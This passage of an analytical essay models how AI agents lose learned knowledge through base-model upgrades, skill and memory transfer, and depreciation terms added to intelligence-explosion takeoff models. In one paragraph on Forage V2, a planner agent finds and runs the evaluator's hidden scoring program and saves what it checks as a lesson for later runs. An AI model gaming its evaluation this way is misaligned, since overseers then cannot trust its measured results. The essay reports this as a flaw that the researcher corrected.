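| New model, retrained on the owner's tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| New model, trained to imitate the old personal model | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |

Dropping the personal adapter lowers accuracy by 15.4 points in the first upgrade and 12.1 in the second. Retraining on the owner's tags restores the accuracy, so the new models still need the knowledge in those tags. A stronger base model may well be better with films overall, but it can't learn one person's taste from its general training.

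An adapter trained for an old model sometimes still loads on its replacement. Chen and colleagues copied personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same layers and vocabulary but different weights, and accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 58.9% to 51.6%. The new release scored 44.5% with the general adapter and 58.3% after retraining, so copying the old adapters gave about half the gain of retraining. With the copied adapters, the new release also got wrong 23% of the questions the old model had answered correctly, which an owner might notice more than the drop in average accuracy.

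Retraining needs the owner's tags, which the phone may have deleted for privacy. *Heirloom* works without them by using the old personal model as a teacher. The phone runs the old model on stored film descriptions and records the probability it gives to each of the 15 tags. It then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities, so the two models never have to fit in memory together. The recorded probabilities for 128 films take up less than 4 kilobytes. Training on the probabilities instead of just the top tag added 1.8 to 3.3 points, presumably because they also show how close the other tags were.

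After this migration, accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below the old personal model's to 1.9 points above it. To check that the personal knowledge mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with the old general model as the teacher, and accuracy was 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model's. Without stored descriptions, the phone could use public ones or have the new model generate some, and accuracy was then 0.5 to 2.2 points below the old personal model's. For the 4B upgrade, migration with stored descriptions took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery.

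Imitation also copies the old model's mistakes. On a headline-writing task, retraining on the owner's real headlines beat imitation for nine of ten users. Imitation works only while the old model is still on the phone, so the maker has to leave it there long enough. Chen and colleagues tested one upgrade at a time. For the 4B upgrade, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1.3 to +2.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a one-point loss. With three upgrades a year, losing one point each time would remove six points in two years, nearly half the gain from personalization.

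### Reusing old weight changes

A company that has kept its training data can fine-tune again, but one with thousands of adapters would have to do so thousands of times. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten this work. They simulated upgrades by training Llama 3.1 8B on more text, then attached an adapter made for the original model. The adapter did worse than it had on the original but better than no adapter. The extra training came in four rounds, on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news. Of the upgraded versions, the old adapter worked best on the last, so the kind of change seems to matter more than the number of changes.

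The comparison with no adapter makes the old adapter look better than it should. Xu and colleagues report that the original model alone scores 26.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, about what guessing would score. Lin and colleagues measured 66.8% for the same model. Some of the adapter's apparent knowledge may only be practice in answering in the expected format.

ReLoRA starts the new adapter from a blend of the old adapter and the base model's weight changes. An automatic search tries 20 blends on a small set of examples and picks the best. Training first keeps the adapter close to this starting point, then lets it move more freely. Across six tasks, this took 5,437 minutes, compared with 12,628 for training new adapters from scratch, and average accuracy was slightly higher (89.9% against 88.8%). Most of the time saved came from having an old adapter to start from, since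 simply attaching it to the new model and continuing to train took 6,671 minutes.

The headline claim that ReLoRA reaches a target quality up to 8.9 times faster is doubtful. It is based on one language task, with 8 hours for ReLoRA and 71 for training from scratch, but the paper's table of complete runs lists less than 47 hours for training from scratch on that task. The total speedup of 2.3 times is more reliable.

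Lin and colleagues' method needs no training, and it worked well between real releases. They added the changes that turned Llama 3.0 into a chat model to the raw version of Llama 3.1. The raw model's score for following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, higher than the 80.5% of Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1. On competition mathematics, its score rose only from 19.3% to 29.9%, while Meta's version scored 50.3%. The shortfall in mathematics seems to come from weaker training for Llama 3.0 rather than a poor fit between the changes and the new model, because adding the Llama 3.1 changes to Llama 3.0 gave 44.7%, well above the 28.8% of Llama 3.0's own chat version.

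These results differ largely because some pairs of models are more closely related than others. With the OLMo checkpoints, changes learned on the fourth version raised the fifth from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly, while changes from the first two badly damaged it. Llama 3.0 and 3.1 were evidently close enough for changes to transfer. The two Qwen3-4B releases were close enough for the adapter to load and keep half its value, but there was no direct way to copy it from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. Imitation still works there because it transfers the old model's answers instead of its weights, and any new model can learn from those answers.

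### Do skills help the next model?

An upgrade usually puts a stronger model in charge of skills that a weaker one learned. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, tested this. Their system, Recuris, studies an agent's failures and builds a package of skills, rules for tracking unfinished steps, and checks on whether an action worked. They built one package for each kind of customer-service work from the failures of a mid-sized model, Doubao-2.0-Pro, and gave it unchanged to three others:

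| Model | Retail, without | Retail, with | Gain | Airline, without | Airline, with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 58.1% | 81.4% | 23.3 | 75.5% | 80.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 76.1% | 17.8 | 79.0% | 86.0% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.4% | 87.9% | 15.6 | 89.5% | 90.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.5% | 78.3% | 4.8 | 86.5% | 85.0% | −1.5 |

In retail, most of the gain carried over to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On airline tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.5% without a package, compared with 80.5% for Doubao with one, so a company switching from Doubao to Claude Opus 5 could delete the package and lose almost nothing.

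Gemini 3.7 Flash, by contrast, had room to improve in retail, because it did worse without the package than Doubao did with it. It gained 4.8 points, which could be chance, while Claude Opus 5 gained three times as much from almost the same starting score. Gemini seems to have needed most of the package's benefit but not received it, though confirming that would take a package built from Gemini's own failures.

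The gains that carried over may have come more from tracking and checking unfinished steps than from a library of skills. In a separate test on Doubao, tracking and checking added 23.9 points in retail without any skills, while the skills alone added 2.0. The retail scores cover all 114 tasks, including 28 that Yu and colleagues used to build or screen packages, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

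### Why a ratio of scores misleads

*SkillAdam* (2026) measures transfer differently. It improves written skills through repeated trials with GPT-5.5, then gives them to the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. Its retention ratio is the score on the new model divided by the score on the old one, both with the skill. If b is a model's score without the skill and g is the gain from it, then:

retention ratio = (b_new + g_new) / (b_old + g_old)

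The ratio changes whenever b changes, even if the skill is worth as much as before. Suppose a skill adds 10 points to any model. If the old model scores 80 without it and the new one scores 40, the ratio is 50/90, or 56%, and the skill appears to have lost nearly half its value.

*SkillAdam* also gives both models' scores without a skill, so it is possible to calculate how much of the gain carried over. The third column shows the ratio that each test would give with no skill at all:

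| Test | Ratio with the skill | Ratio with no skill | Gain on GPT-5.5 | Gain on GPT-5.4-mini | Share of gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 90% | 98% | 9.8 | 3.0 | 31% |
| Scanned documents | 99% | 91% | 13.5 | 19.8 | 147% |
| Spreadsheets | 80% | 86% | 39.3 | 28.9 | 74% |
| Household tasks | 92% | 87% | 6.0 | 9.7 | 162% |
| Mathematics | 49% | 39% | 30.1 | 18.4 | 61% |
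| Treasury reports | 77% | 67% | 39.0 | 33.7 | 86% |

The search skill was one of the best by the ratio but the worst by the share of the gain. The mathematics skill did worst by the ratio. Even with no skill, the ratio for the search questions would have been 98%, because the two models are almost equally good at them. The shares are also unreliable where the original gain was small, as with the household tasks, because each model attempted each task only once.

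A skill can have a high retention ratio even if it lowers a model's score. A rival method's skill for household tasks has a retention ratio of 76%, yet GPT-5.4-mini scored 66.4% with it and 73.1% without it.

In an upgrade, the error is in the opposite direction, because a better model raises the score regardless of whether the skill helps. For the shop's refund agent, the ratio at the upgrade would be 80/70, or 114%, even though the net gain from its notes fell from 20 points to 4.

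This kind of harm is common when skills move to weaker models, as happens when a company switches to a cheaper one. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models published skills that had helped a strong model, testing eight combinations of model and task. In six of the eight, the weaker model did worse than with no skill. For example, Anthropic's spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%.

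Lan and colleagues attribute this to steps that the skill leaves out but a strong model takes anyway, such as reopening a workbook to check the edited cells. They compared the two models' attempts and had another model add the missing steps to the skill. GPT-5.4-mini then scored 51.5%. The revised skill also raised GPT-5.4's score, to 81.3%, so the strong model had apparently been skipping some of those steps too. Spelling out steps helped much less when the weaker model couldn't carry them out. On questions about old Treasury reports, GPT-4.1-mini scored 17.1% with no skill, 8.6% with the original skills and 18.6% with the revised ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% with the original skills.

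## How far does the comparison with firms hold?

The industrial studies are useful for studying agents mainly because they provide a method for measuring how much experience remains after losses. Their depreciation rates are much harder to apply to agents, partly because a developer can copy and restore an agent's notes, skills and weights.

### Copying and restoring an agent's state

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a complete copy of an agent's memory every time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo a change, and the system searches short descriptions of the saved versions for the one the user means. After the system restores that version, the agent can read only what was in its memory then, and should answer as if it had learned nothing since. Su and colleagues report that this worked substantially better than prompts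 or searches alone.

Full copies of an agent's memory take little storage because they are text. If each write adds a 500-byte entry, the memory is half a megabyte after 1,000 writes, and the copies saved after every write total about 250 megabytes. Developers can therefore choose whether some of an agent's losses are permanent. If they keep old versions, they can recover a note that the agent rewrote badly or a skill that it deleted to make room for another.

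Restoring an old version also removes any improvements made since. Suppose the shop's refund agent damages its clothing notes in June, which lowers its score by 5 points, and the shop finds out in September. By then, the agent has gained 4 points from learning about a new courier and 3 from correcting its note on the returns period. If the shop restores the May version, it recovers 5 points and loses 7. It would do better to copy only the old clothing notes into the current memory, which is easy with text but not with fine-tuned weights.

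Restoring doesn't fix outdated knowledge either, and here it brings back a returns rule that the agent had already corrected. It also doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. Su and colleagues limit their system to the agent's own memory, so a refund that the agent paid by mistake stays paid. A company that rents its base model can copy the agent's notes but not the model that wrote them, so it can't restore the whole agent if the vendor withdraws the model.

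### Loss by the month and loss by the event

When a producer adds nothing, the knowledge-stock equation gives the stock after t months as:

K(t) = K(0) · λ^t

An agent's losses come mostly at particular moments, such as when a developer updates it, a tool changes or a new base model arrives. If s_i is the share of the stock that survives event i, then after m events:

K(t) = K(0) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_m

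Time matters here only because more events happen in a longer period.

Firms also lose knowledge in steps, whenever someone leaves. A constant rate suits a large shipyard because the steps are small and there are many of them. If each of 4,000 workers independently has a 5% chance of leaving in a given month, the yard will lose between 4.3% and 5.7% of them in about 95% of months. An AI agent's vendor might have a one-in-six chance of replacing the base model each month, with each replacement destroying 30% of the agent's stock of knowledge. The agent would also lose 5% a month on average, but in any given month it would lose either 30% or nothing. Running a thousand agents on the same model wouldn't make the losses steadier, because they would all lose 30% on the same day.

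Suppose the base model changes exactly twice a year, 70% of the stock survives each change, and nothing is lost in between. After a year, 49% is left, which gives a fitted λ of 0.942. That looks like a factory that forgets fairly slowly. But the fitted rate is right only while the upgrades keep the same pace:

| Upgrades in the next year | Stock left, counting events | Stock left, using λ = 0.942 |
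|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49% |
| 1 | 70% | 49% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 24% | 49% |
| 6 | 12% | 49% |

The result also depends on when the developer measures. Measured over three months without an upgrade, λ is 1 and the forecast is no loss. If the three months include an upgrade, λ is 0.89 and the forecast is that 24% will be left after a year. With two upgrades a year, the first forecast is about twice the true figure and the second is about half of it.

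Event losses change what sets the ceiling as well. If the agent adds q to its stock every month and the base model changes every T months, the stock just before each change levels off where K* = sK* + qT, and therefore:

K* = qT / (1 − s)

If upgrades come every six months and 70% of the agent's experience survives each one, the ceiling is 20 months' worth of experience, which drops to 14 at the upgrade. If they come every two months, the ceiling is under 7. The amount the agent learns between upgrades is qT, so tripling both its learning speed and the frequency of upgrades leaves the ceiling unchanged. With a fixed monthly λ, learning three times as fast would triple the ceiling.

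Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives a similar ceiling from different assumptions. In one version of the model, a learner meets one situation after another. Each time, it masters the situation with probability w if it couldn't already handle it, or forgets how to handle it with probability u if it could. The share of situations it can handle levels off at w/(w + u), which is 75% if w is 0.3 and u is 0.1. Meeting twice as many situations a month gets the learner to that level sooner but doesn't raise it, and a learner that meets none forgets nothing.

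The model leaves out interference and generalization, as Novikov acknowledges, so it is too simple to forecast an agent's performance. It is more useful as a warning against inferring a learner's mechanism from the shape of its learning curve, because Novikov shows that quite different mechanisms can produce the same shape. A fitted λ has the same limitation, since 0.942 could come from steady staff turnover or from two sudden losses a year.

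### Learning from other producers

Argote and colleagues (1990) also tested whether knowledge passed between shipyards. Yards that opened later started out more productive, apparently because they had learned from the yards already at work. But once a yard was building ships, it didn't seem to benefit from what the others were learning. In the pizza study, know-how passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners.

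Agents can read a shared store at any time, even long after they have started work. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents serving different users a shared store of procedures, while each agent kept its own user's preferences private. On web tasks, the average success rate per step across four models was 36.0% with no memory, 43.3% with the agent's own memory and 46.5% with the shared store as well. The test favored sharing because it excluded an agent's own earlier experience of the same website. On a coding test, sharing added 0.2 to 2.9 points.

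Sharing too much lowered performance. Gemma 4-26B scored 50.1 on coding when agents could also see other users' preferences, compared with 56.2 when it had only its own memory. *MemCo* (2026) likewise notes that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment.

The receiving model matters too. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lessons from its own attempts or from those of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family:

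| Source of the lessons | Competition mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| The small model's own attempts | 60.0% | 42.7% |
| The larger model's attempts | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Comparing several attempts by the small model | 58.4% | 73.3% |
| Comparing attempts by both models | 67.0% | 74.4% |

The small model did worse with the larger model's lessons than with none. Lessons drawn from comparing the two models' attempts worked best, though in programming nearly all of that gain came from comparing attempts rather than from having a second model. These models are old and small, so the harm may be less common now.

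Newer models have had more success. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three Minecraft agents that kept their personal histories private but shared programs and advice, noting when each piece of advice applied. A new group on a different model survived better and explored further when it started with an earlier group's knowledge. All the groups played in copies of one Minecraft world, so the experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge would help in another.

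### A weaker model with a stronger model's lessons

In *Forage V2*, Xie (April 2026) tested transfer on a task closer to office work, which was to list every desktop graphics card that Nvidia released between 1990 and 2024. There is no definitive list, partly because people disagree about whether two versions of a card with different memory are separate products. An evaluator agent estimates how many products exist and writes a program to measure progress, and a planner agent writes programs that collect them. Neither can see the other's code. After each run, both write down lessons, such as which websites block automated visitors, and the system adds these to a store without altering older entries.

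Claude Opus 4.6 did the task six times, starting from an empty store. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, then did six runs with no lessons and six that started with the lessons from Opus, unedited:

| | Opus | Sonnet, no lessons | Sonnet, with lessons from Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of products found | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Average cost per run | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |
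| Estimated number of products | 265–303 | 320–411 | 266–359 |

The lower cost is the best evidence that the lessons helped. If the runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in seventy experiments. A plausible reason for the lower cost is that one of the lessons from Opus was to write a list of known products straight into the program and then search for whatever was missing. Without lessons, Sonnet spent several rounds fixing errors in data it had extracted from Wikipedia tables.

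The improvement in the share of products found is much less certain, because each run's share was calculated from that run's own estimate of the total. Finding 93% of 320 products means finding about 298, which is more than the total of 266 estimated in half of the runs with lessons. Xie attributes the higher totals to duplicates, which is probably right, but there is no outside list to check against.

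Xie considers the agreement on 266 the strongest evidence of transfer, since three separate runs arrived at it. However, none of the Opus runs had ended at 266, and in the last run the evaluator justified the figure by citing entries from earlier runs. The number must therefore have entered the store during Sonnet's own runs, and the later ones may have copied it. Xie concedes that such anchoring is possible. In the first of Sonnet's runs with the store, when it held only the lessons from Opus, Sonnet put the total at 359, well within the range it gave without lessons.

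The evidence that Opus itself improved is weaker still. Its store grew from nothing to 54 lessons in six runs, but it took four rounds to find everything on its own list in the first run and in every run after that. The cost fell only from $5.61 to $4.38. The 54 is a cumulative count, so it is a poor measure of how useful the lessons were.

On a research-level mathematics question, Sonnet scored 100% in every run, with or without lessons. On a harder question, five in six runs produced something with the lessons and four in six without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The tasks did not change between runs, so the experiment is evidence about passing knowledge on, but not about how long that knowledge lasts.

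A shared store also passes on mistakes, much faster than a bad habit would have spread from one shipyard to others. In an early version of the system, the planner found the evaluator's hidden scoring program and ran it. The planner then recorded, as a lesson, what the program checked for, and later runs inherited that lesson. Xie excluded those runs from the results and moved the two agents' files into separate workspaces.

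### Is technology a safe place to keep knowledge?

Knowledge built into technology lasted longest at the car-parts suppliers. Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that this holds for technology that follows fixed rules but not for machine learning. A machine-learning model is trained on past data, so its predictions become less accurate as conditions change, and people have to keep repairing it.

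The repairs depend on expertise that the model may wear down. The University of Passau's summary of the argument, *The AI knowledge trap*, uses the example of factory quality control. Once a model does the inspections, employees practice less, forget or leave, and new ones never learn the job properly. When the model needs updating, fewer people can tell which of its predictions are wrong, and some employees may have picked up its errors.

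If this is right, the rate of loss rises over time, which a constant λ can't represent. Suppose drift costs the model 20 points of accuracy a year and the experts can at first repair 90% of the damage, so 2 points a year are lost for good. If the experts lose 15% of their remaining skill every year, after five years they can repair only 40%, and the permanent loss is 12 points a year.

Gerlach and Lange present a theory, with no new data on how often this happens. For agents, the crucial step is the one where people make the repairs. An agent depends less on human experts if it can check its own notes against current documentation or the results of its actions. But agents with experience often stop checking, as seen in the tests with silently changed tools, so someone still has to notice when the notes are out of date.

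Beraja and Talamàs are far more optimistic. In Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, AI helps firms learn faster, for example by making information that is scattered across a company easy to find. They ask what would happen to the economy if young firms were as productive as mature ones, and if founders could tell in advance which businesses would survive. Their answer is a simple formula:

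new output / current output = (y · ℓ)^(1−ν)

Here y is the size of a mature business relative to the average, ℓ is its expected lifespan relative to the average, and ν measures how much a firm's output grows as it adds workers. In US data for 2023, workplaces more than 46 years old were about three times the average size and had about seven times the average expected lifespan. With the usual ν of 0.75, the ratio is 21^0.25, or about 2, so output would double. The gain is 60% if firms count as mature after 20 years and 22% if they count as mature after 5. Only about a quarter of the increase comes from higher productivity, and the rest comes from having more firms, because they last longer.

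The data on firms are real, but the effect of AI is an assumption. The formula starts from knowledge net of forgetting, because the size of mature firms already reflects whatever they have forgotten. It then assigns young firms the productivity of mature ones throughout their youth, without deducting anything for AI memory that goes out of date.

In terms of the knowledge stock, Beraja and Talamàs describe a rise in q, the rate of learning, while Gerlach and Lange describe a fall in λ. Both could happen at once. If a technology doubles a firm's rate of learning but also raises its monthly loss from 5% to 10%, the ceiling stays at 20 months' worth of learning at the original rate, but the firm approaches it faster. Starting from nothing, it has 9.4 months' worth after half a year instead of 5.3. The technology would therefore help a new firm a great deal but hardly help an old one, which is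 already near the ceiling.

### Which industrial results apply to agents

For agents, as for firms, the basic method is to subtract losses and compare a producer with what it could do without its experience. The warning about cumulative counts applies to 54 saved lessons as much as to 2,580 Liberty ships. Gains also have a ceiling in both cases as long as losses keep happening, although for agents it depends on how much they learn between loss events.

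The depreciation rates estimated for firms don't apply to agents. A monthly persistence of 0.94 to 1 reflects people leaving, skills getting rusty and products changing at particular factories, and an agent has no staff who can leave. The part due to product changes might apply, since facts about a product go out of date equally fast whether a worker or an agent holds them. But most of the industrial estimates combine this part with the other causes, so it can't be separated out.

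A developer can instead estimate how much of an agent's knowledge survives each kind of event and how often each kind will happen. If 70% survives a new base model and 98% survives a tool change, then two new models and ten tool changes in a year leave 40%. Doubling the tool changes to 20 would leave 33%, and doubling the new models to four instead would leave 20%.

These estimates also need to be separate for each kind of knowledge. Suppose half of the stock is facts about customers, which survive every upgrade, and half is workarounds, of which 40% survive each upgrade. The first upgrade leaves 70% of the total. A developer who assumed that every later upgrade would also leave 70% would expect 12% to remain after six, but just over 50% would remain, nearly all of it facts about customers.

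## What does depreciation do to a model of AI takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Standard models of takeoff speed assume that AI systems take over AI research and that every improvement they find lasts forever. Adding depreciation changes the speed surprisingly little, even at the fastest rate economists estimated for wartime shipyards. It has a larger effect on how far software improves before progress stops, and on the value of what agents learn at work.

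### How the feedback works

These models describe how fast software could improve if computing hardware stayed fixed. Software here means everything other than hardware that makes an AI better, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the programs around the model. The software level, A, doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware.

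Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two AIs. Ideas get harder to find, so the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers. The doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

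The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the example, r is about 0.63 (ln 2 / ln 3) if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of software, and about 1.71 if it grows by half. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long.

The same feedback can be written as an equation:

growth of A = a · A^(α − β)

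Growth is the monthly growth rate of A in continuous time. A is 1 when AI takes over the research, and a is the growth rate at that moment. The exponent α measures how much extra research labor speeds up progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = α/β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is 1.2. Doubling the software then doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises the pace of progress by 23%, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which lowers the pace by 16%. Progress therefore gets about 3.5% faster with each doubling.

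### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Three parameters do most of the work:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
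| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the speed-up comes partly from surveys of AI researchers. Their direct answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, while their answers about separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. The estimate of the distance to the limits is mostly guesswork, based on the observation that a human brain seems to need much less computation for a lifetime of learning than an AI needs for training.

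In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year or less. In about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, and the model attributes half of that progress to growth in compute. Because the model now holds compute fixed, software has to make six years' worth of its usual progress to produce three years of overall progress. The model assumes that software has been doubling every three months, so this takes 24 doublings.

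If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, a speed-up of six would be enough. A speed-up drawn from Forethought's distribution has a 60% chance of being at least that large, so the headline result depends heavily on the initial jump as well as on whether progress accelerates afterwards. Davidson and Houlden write that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted".

The model has no loss term. In the simulation, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, but this only makes new improvements harder to find. If all research stopped, A would stay where it was. In one variant, the company has to use some of its gains to retrain models faster, which hardly changes the results. This variant accounts for what it takes to produce new models, but it doesn't remove any old knowledge.

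### Adding a loss term

The extension below is an original derivation, not a published result. It subtracts the depreciation rate from growth:

growth of A = a · A^(α − β) − δ

A doubling time of three months is a growth rate of 0.231 a month, and an eightfold speed-up raises it to 1.85. We set the depreciation rate, δ, at 0.288 a month, which corresponds to a persistence (λ) of 0.75, the first estimate for the Liberty yards. For now, we treat 1.85 as the growth rate before losses.

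If r is below 1, research adds proportionally less as software improves, while depreciation keeps removing the same share. Growth stops where the two are equal:

A* = (a/δ)^(1/(β − α))

With α at 0.3 and β at 0.5, r is 0.6 and the ceiling is about 11,000 times the starting level. That is 13.4 doublings, or 1.7 years of overall AI progress. Without losses, progress would keep slowing but never stop.

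If r equals 1, growth is constant at a − δ, or 1.56 a month. Software doubles every 13.5 days instead of every 11.4.

If r is above 1, there is a threshold. Growth is positive, and accelerates, only if:

A > (δ/a)^(1/(α − β))

Below this threshold, software loses value faster than research can replace it. The hardware then supports fewer useful AI researchers, which slows research and makes the software decline further. Since A starts at 1, the company starts above the threshold if a is greater than δ. Even Forethought's lowest speed-up gives an a of 0.46, well above the δ of 0.288.

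Close to the threshold, losses cause a long delay. With r at 1.2 and a at only 0.30, the date at which the equation predicts infinite software moves from 5.6 years away to 18.5. With a at 1.85, it moves only from 10.8 months to 11.8. This table shows how many times software doubles in the first six months, with a at 1.85 and α at 0.3:

| r | No losses | λ = 0.97 | λ = 0.75 | In the long run with λ = 0.75 |
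|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 6.9 | Stops after 13.4 doublings |
| 1 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 13.5 | Grows steadily, 16% more slowly |
| 1.2 | 23.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 | Keeps accelerating |

Losing a quarter of the stock of knowledge every month would be ruinous for a shipyard. In the model, it reduces the number of doublings by less than a fifth, because automated research adds so much each month that the loss is small by comparison.

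This pattern fits the more general analysis in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), which shows that runaway growth requires the growth rate to stay positive at every level on the way up. Small changes to the equation usually don't matter unless they make growth zero or negative somewhere along the path. A subtracted term that eventually outweighs the growth term produces a ceiling, as depreciation does when r is below 1. When r is above 1, depreciation outweighs research only at low levels of A, so it produces a threshold instead.

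Ord also explains why the infinite values are unrealistic. Each round of improvement takes time, because someone has to design, train and test the next system. Software can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of a round shrinks toward zero fast enough. If rounds can't get shorter than, say, a week, and each one improves software by the same proportion, growth eventually becomes a fast exponential. Losses would then lower the growth rate by a fixed amount, as they do when r is 1.

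The monthly loss may also not be fixed. If software loses value mainly when something better replaces what it was built for, losses will speed up along with research. If they always cancel a share c of new progress, growth is (1 − c) · a · A^(α − β). The takeoff is then slower throughout, but there is no ceiling or threshold, and r doesn't change.

### How to avoid counting losses twice

The starting rate of 1.85 is already net of any losses. It comes from the observation that software has been doubling every three months, which compares what AI could do at two dates. Any knowledge that lost its value in between would have lowered the later measurement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in training compute can't explain. An estimate made this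 way is also net of losses.

The observed growth rate already reflects depreciation, so subtracting δ from it again gives an absurd result. Today's growth rate would be 0.231 − 0.288, or −0.057, so AI software would be getting worse by more than 5% a month. If losses were 0.288 a month, researchers would have to be adding 0.519 a month to produce the observed growth of 0.231.

With depreciation, an eightfold speed-up could apply to new discoveries or to net growth. If automation multiplied new discoveries by eight and losses stayed the same, net growth would rise from 0.231 to 3.86, almost 17 times. But the surveys asked how much faster AI progress would become, which most naturally means net progress. If net growth is what rises eightfold, it starts at 1.85 and new discoveries start at 2.14.

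With the starting pace fixed in this way, depreciation has no effect on speed when r is 1. When r is 1.2, it makes the takeoff slightly faster, with 25.0 doublings in six months instead of 23.3. When r is 0.6, it makes the takeoff slower, with 7.6 doublings instead of 8.4. The feedback acts on new discoveries, which have to be larger to produce the same net growth when knowledge depreciates, so progress speeds up or slows down more sharply.

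Nor does r need a correction. While humans do the research, the equation is:

growth of A = a · R^α · A^(−β) − δ

R is research effort. If growth is steady, R^α · A^(−β) must be steady too, so α times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A. Therefore:

r = α/β = growth of A / growth of R

The depreciation rate does not appear in this ratio, so an estimate of r from it is valid whether or not software depreciates, as long as growth was steady when researchers measured it.

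Losses would still lower the level at which progress stops. With Forethought's median values, software is about 88 doublings from its limits, or eleven years of overall progress. As r falls along the way, new discoveries become less frequent, until they only make up for losses. This happens after about 48 doublings, or six years' worth, with a λ of 0.75, and after about 57 doublings with a λ of 0.97.

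But research software probably depreciates much more slowly than a shipyard's know-how. A published algorithm isn't lost when workers forget their skills or quit, and anyone can still use it ten years later. It can become less useful as circumstances change, though. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest in a footnote that algorithms suited to GPT-2 may be bad for GPT-4, so the quality of algorithms probably depreciates as companies train larger models. But in a takeoff driven by software alone, computing power is fixed, so this source of loss would largely disappear. Know-how that a company's researchers never write down is more vulnerable, but nobody has measured how much of A depends on it.

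### Experience gained in deployment

What agents learn while working for customers is a separate stock, which behaves more like the shipyards' experience. Call it E. If N agents each add ℓ units of experience a month, the knowledge-stock equation in continuous time becomes:

change in E per month = N · ℓ − δ · E

As at a shipyard with constant output, a fixed workforce reaches a ceiling:

E* = N · ℓ / δ

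With a λ of 0.75, that is 3.5 months' worth of everything the agents learn. (The month-by-month version gives four, because it counts each month's learning before any of it fades.)

A growing workforce has no such ceiling. If the number of agents grows at a steady rate n, total experience approaches:

E = N · ℓ / (n + δ)

The total then grows as fast as the workforce. If the workforce doubles every six months and λ is 0.75, E also doubles every six months, but it is never worth more than about 2.5 months of the current workforce's learning. This assumes the agents learn different things. If a thousand agents all find out that the same website blocks automated visitors, they add only one fact to a shared store, so doubling the workforce may produce much less than twice as much experience.

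Better software lets the same hardware run more agents, so the ceiling on E rises with A. If A levels off and hardware stays fixed, E levels off too. Developers can also turn some deployment experience into research software, for example by training the next base model on records of agents' work. What the new model learns this way no longer depends on the old agents' notes.

Faster research could also make agents lose deployment experience sooner, since each new base model removes some of it. If base models changed eight times as often, the most experience a fixed workforce could accumulate would drop to an eighth, unless the agents also learned eight times as fast.

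A model can deduct losses from E without double counting if E starts as the total of everything agents have learned. The trends that describe A come largely from testing new models, which have no deployment experience yet, so these trends don't show how much of that experience lasts.

### How uncertain is r?

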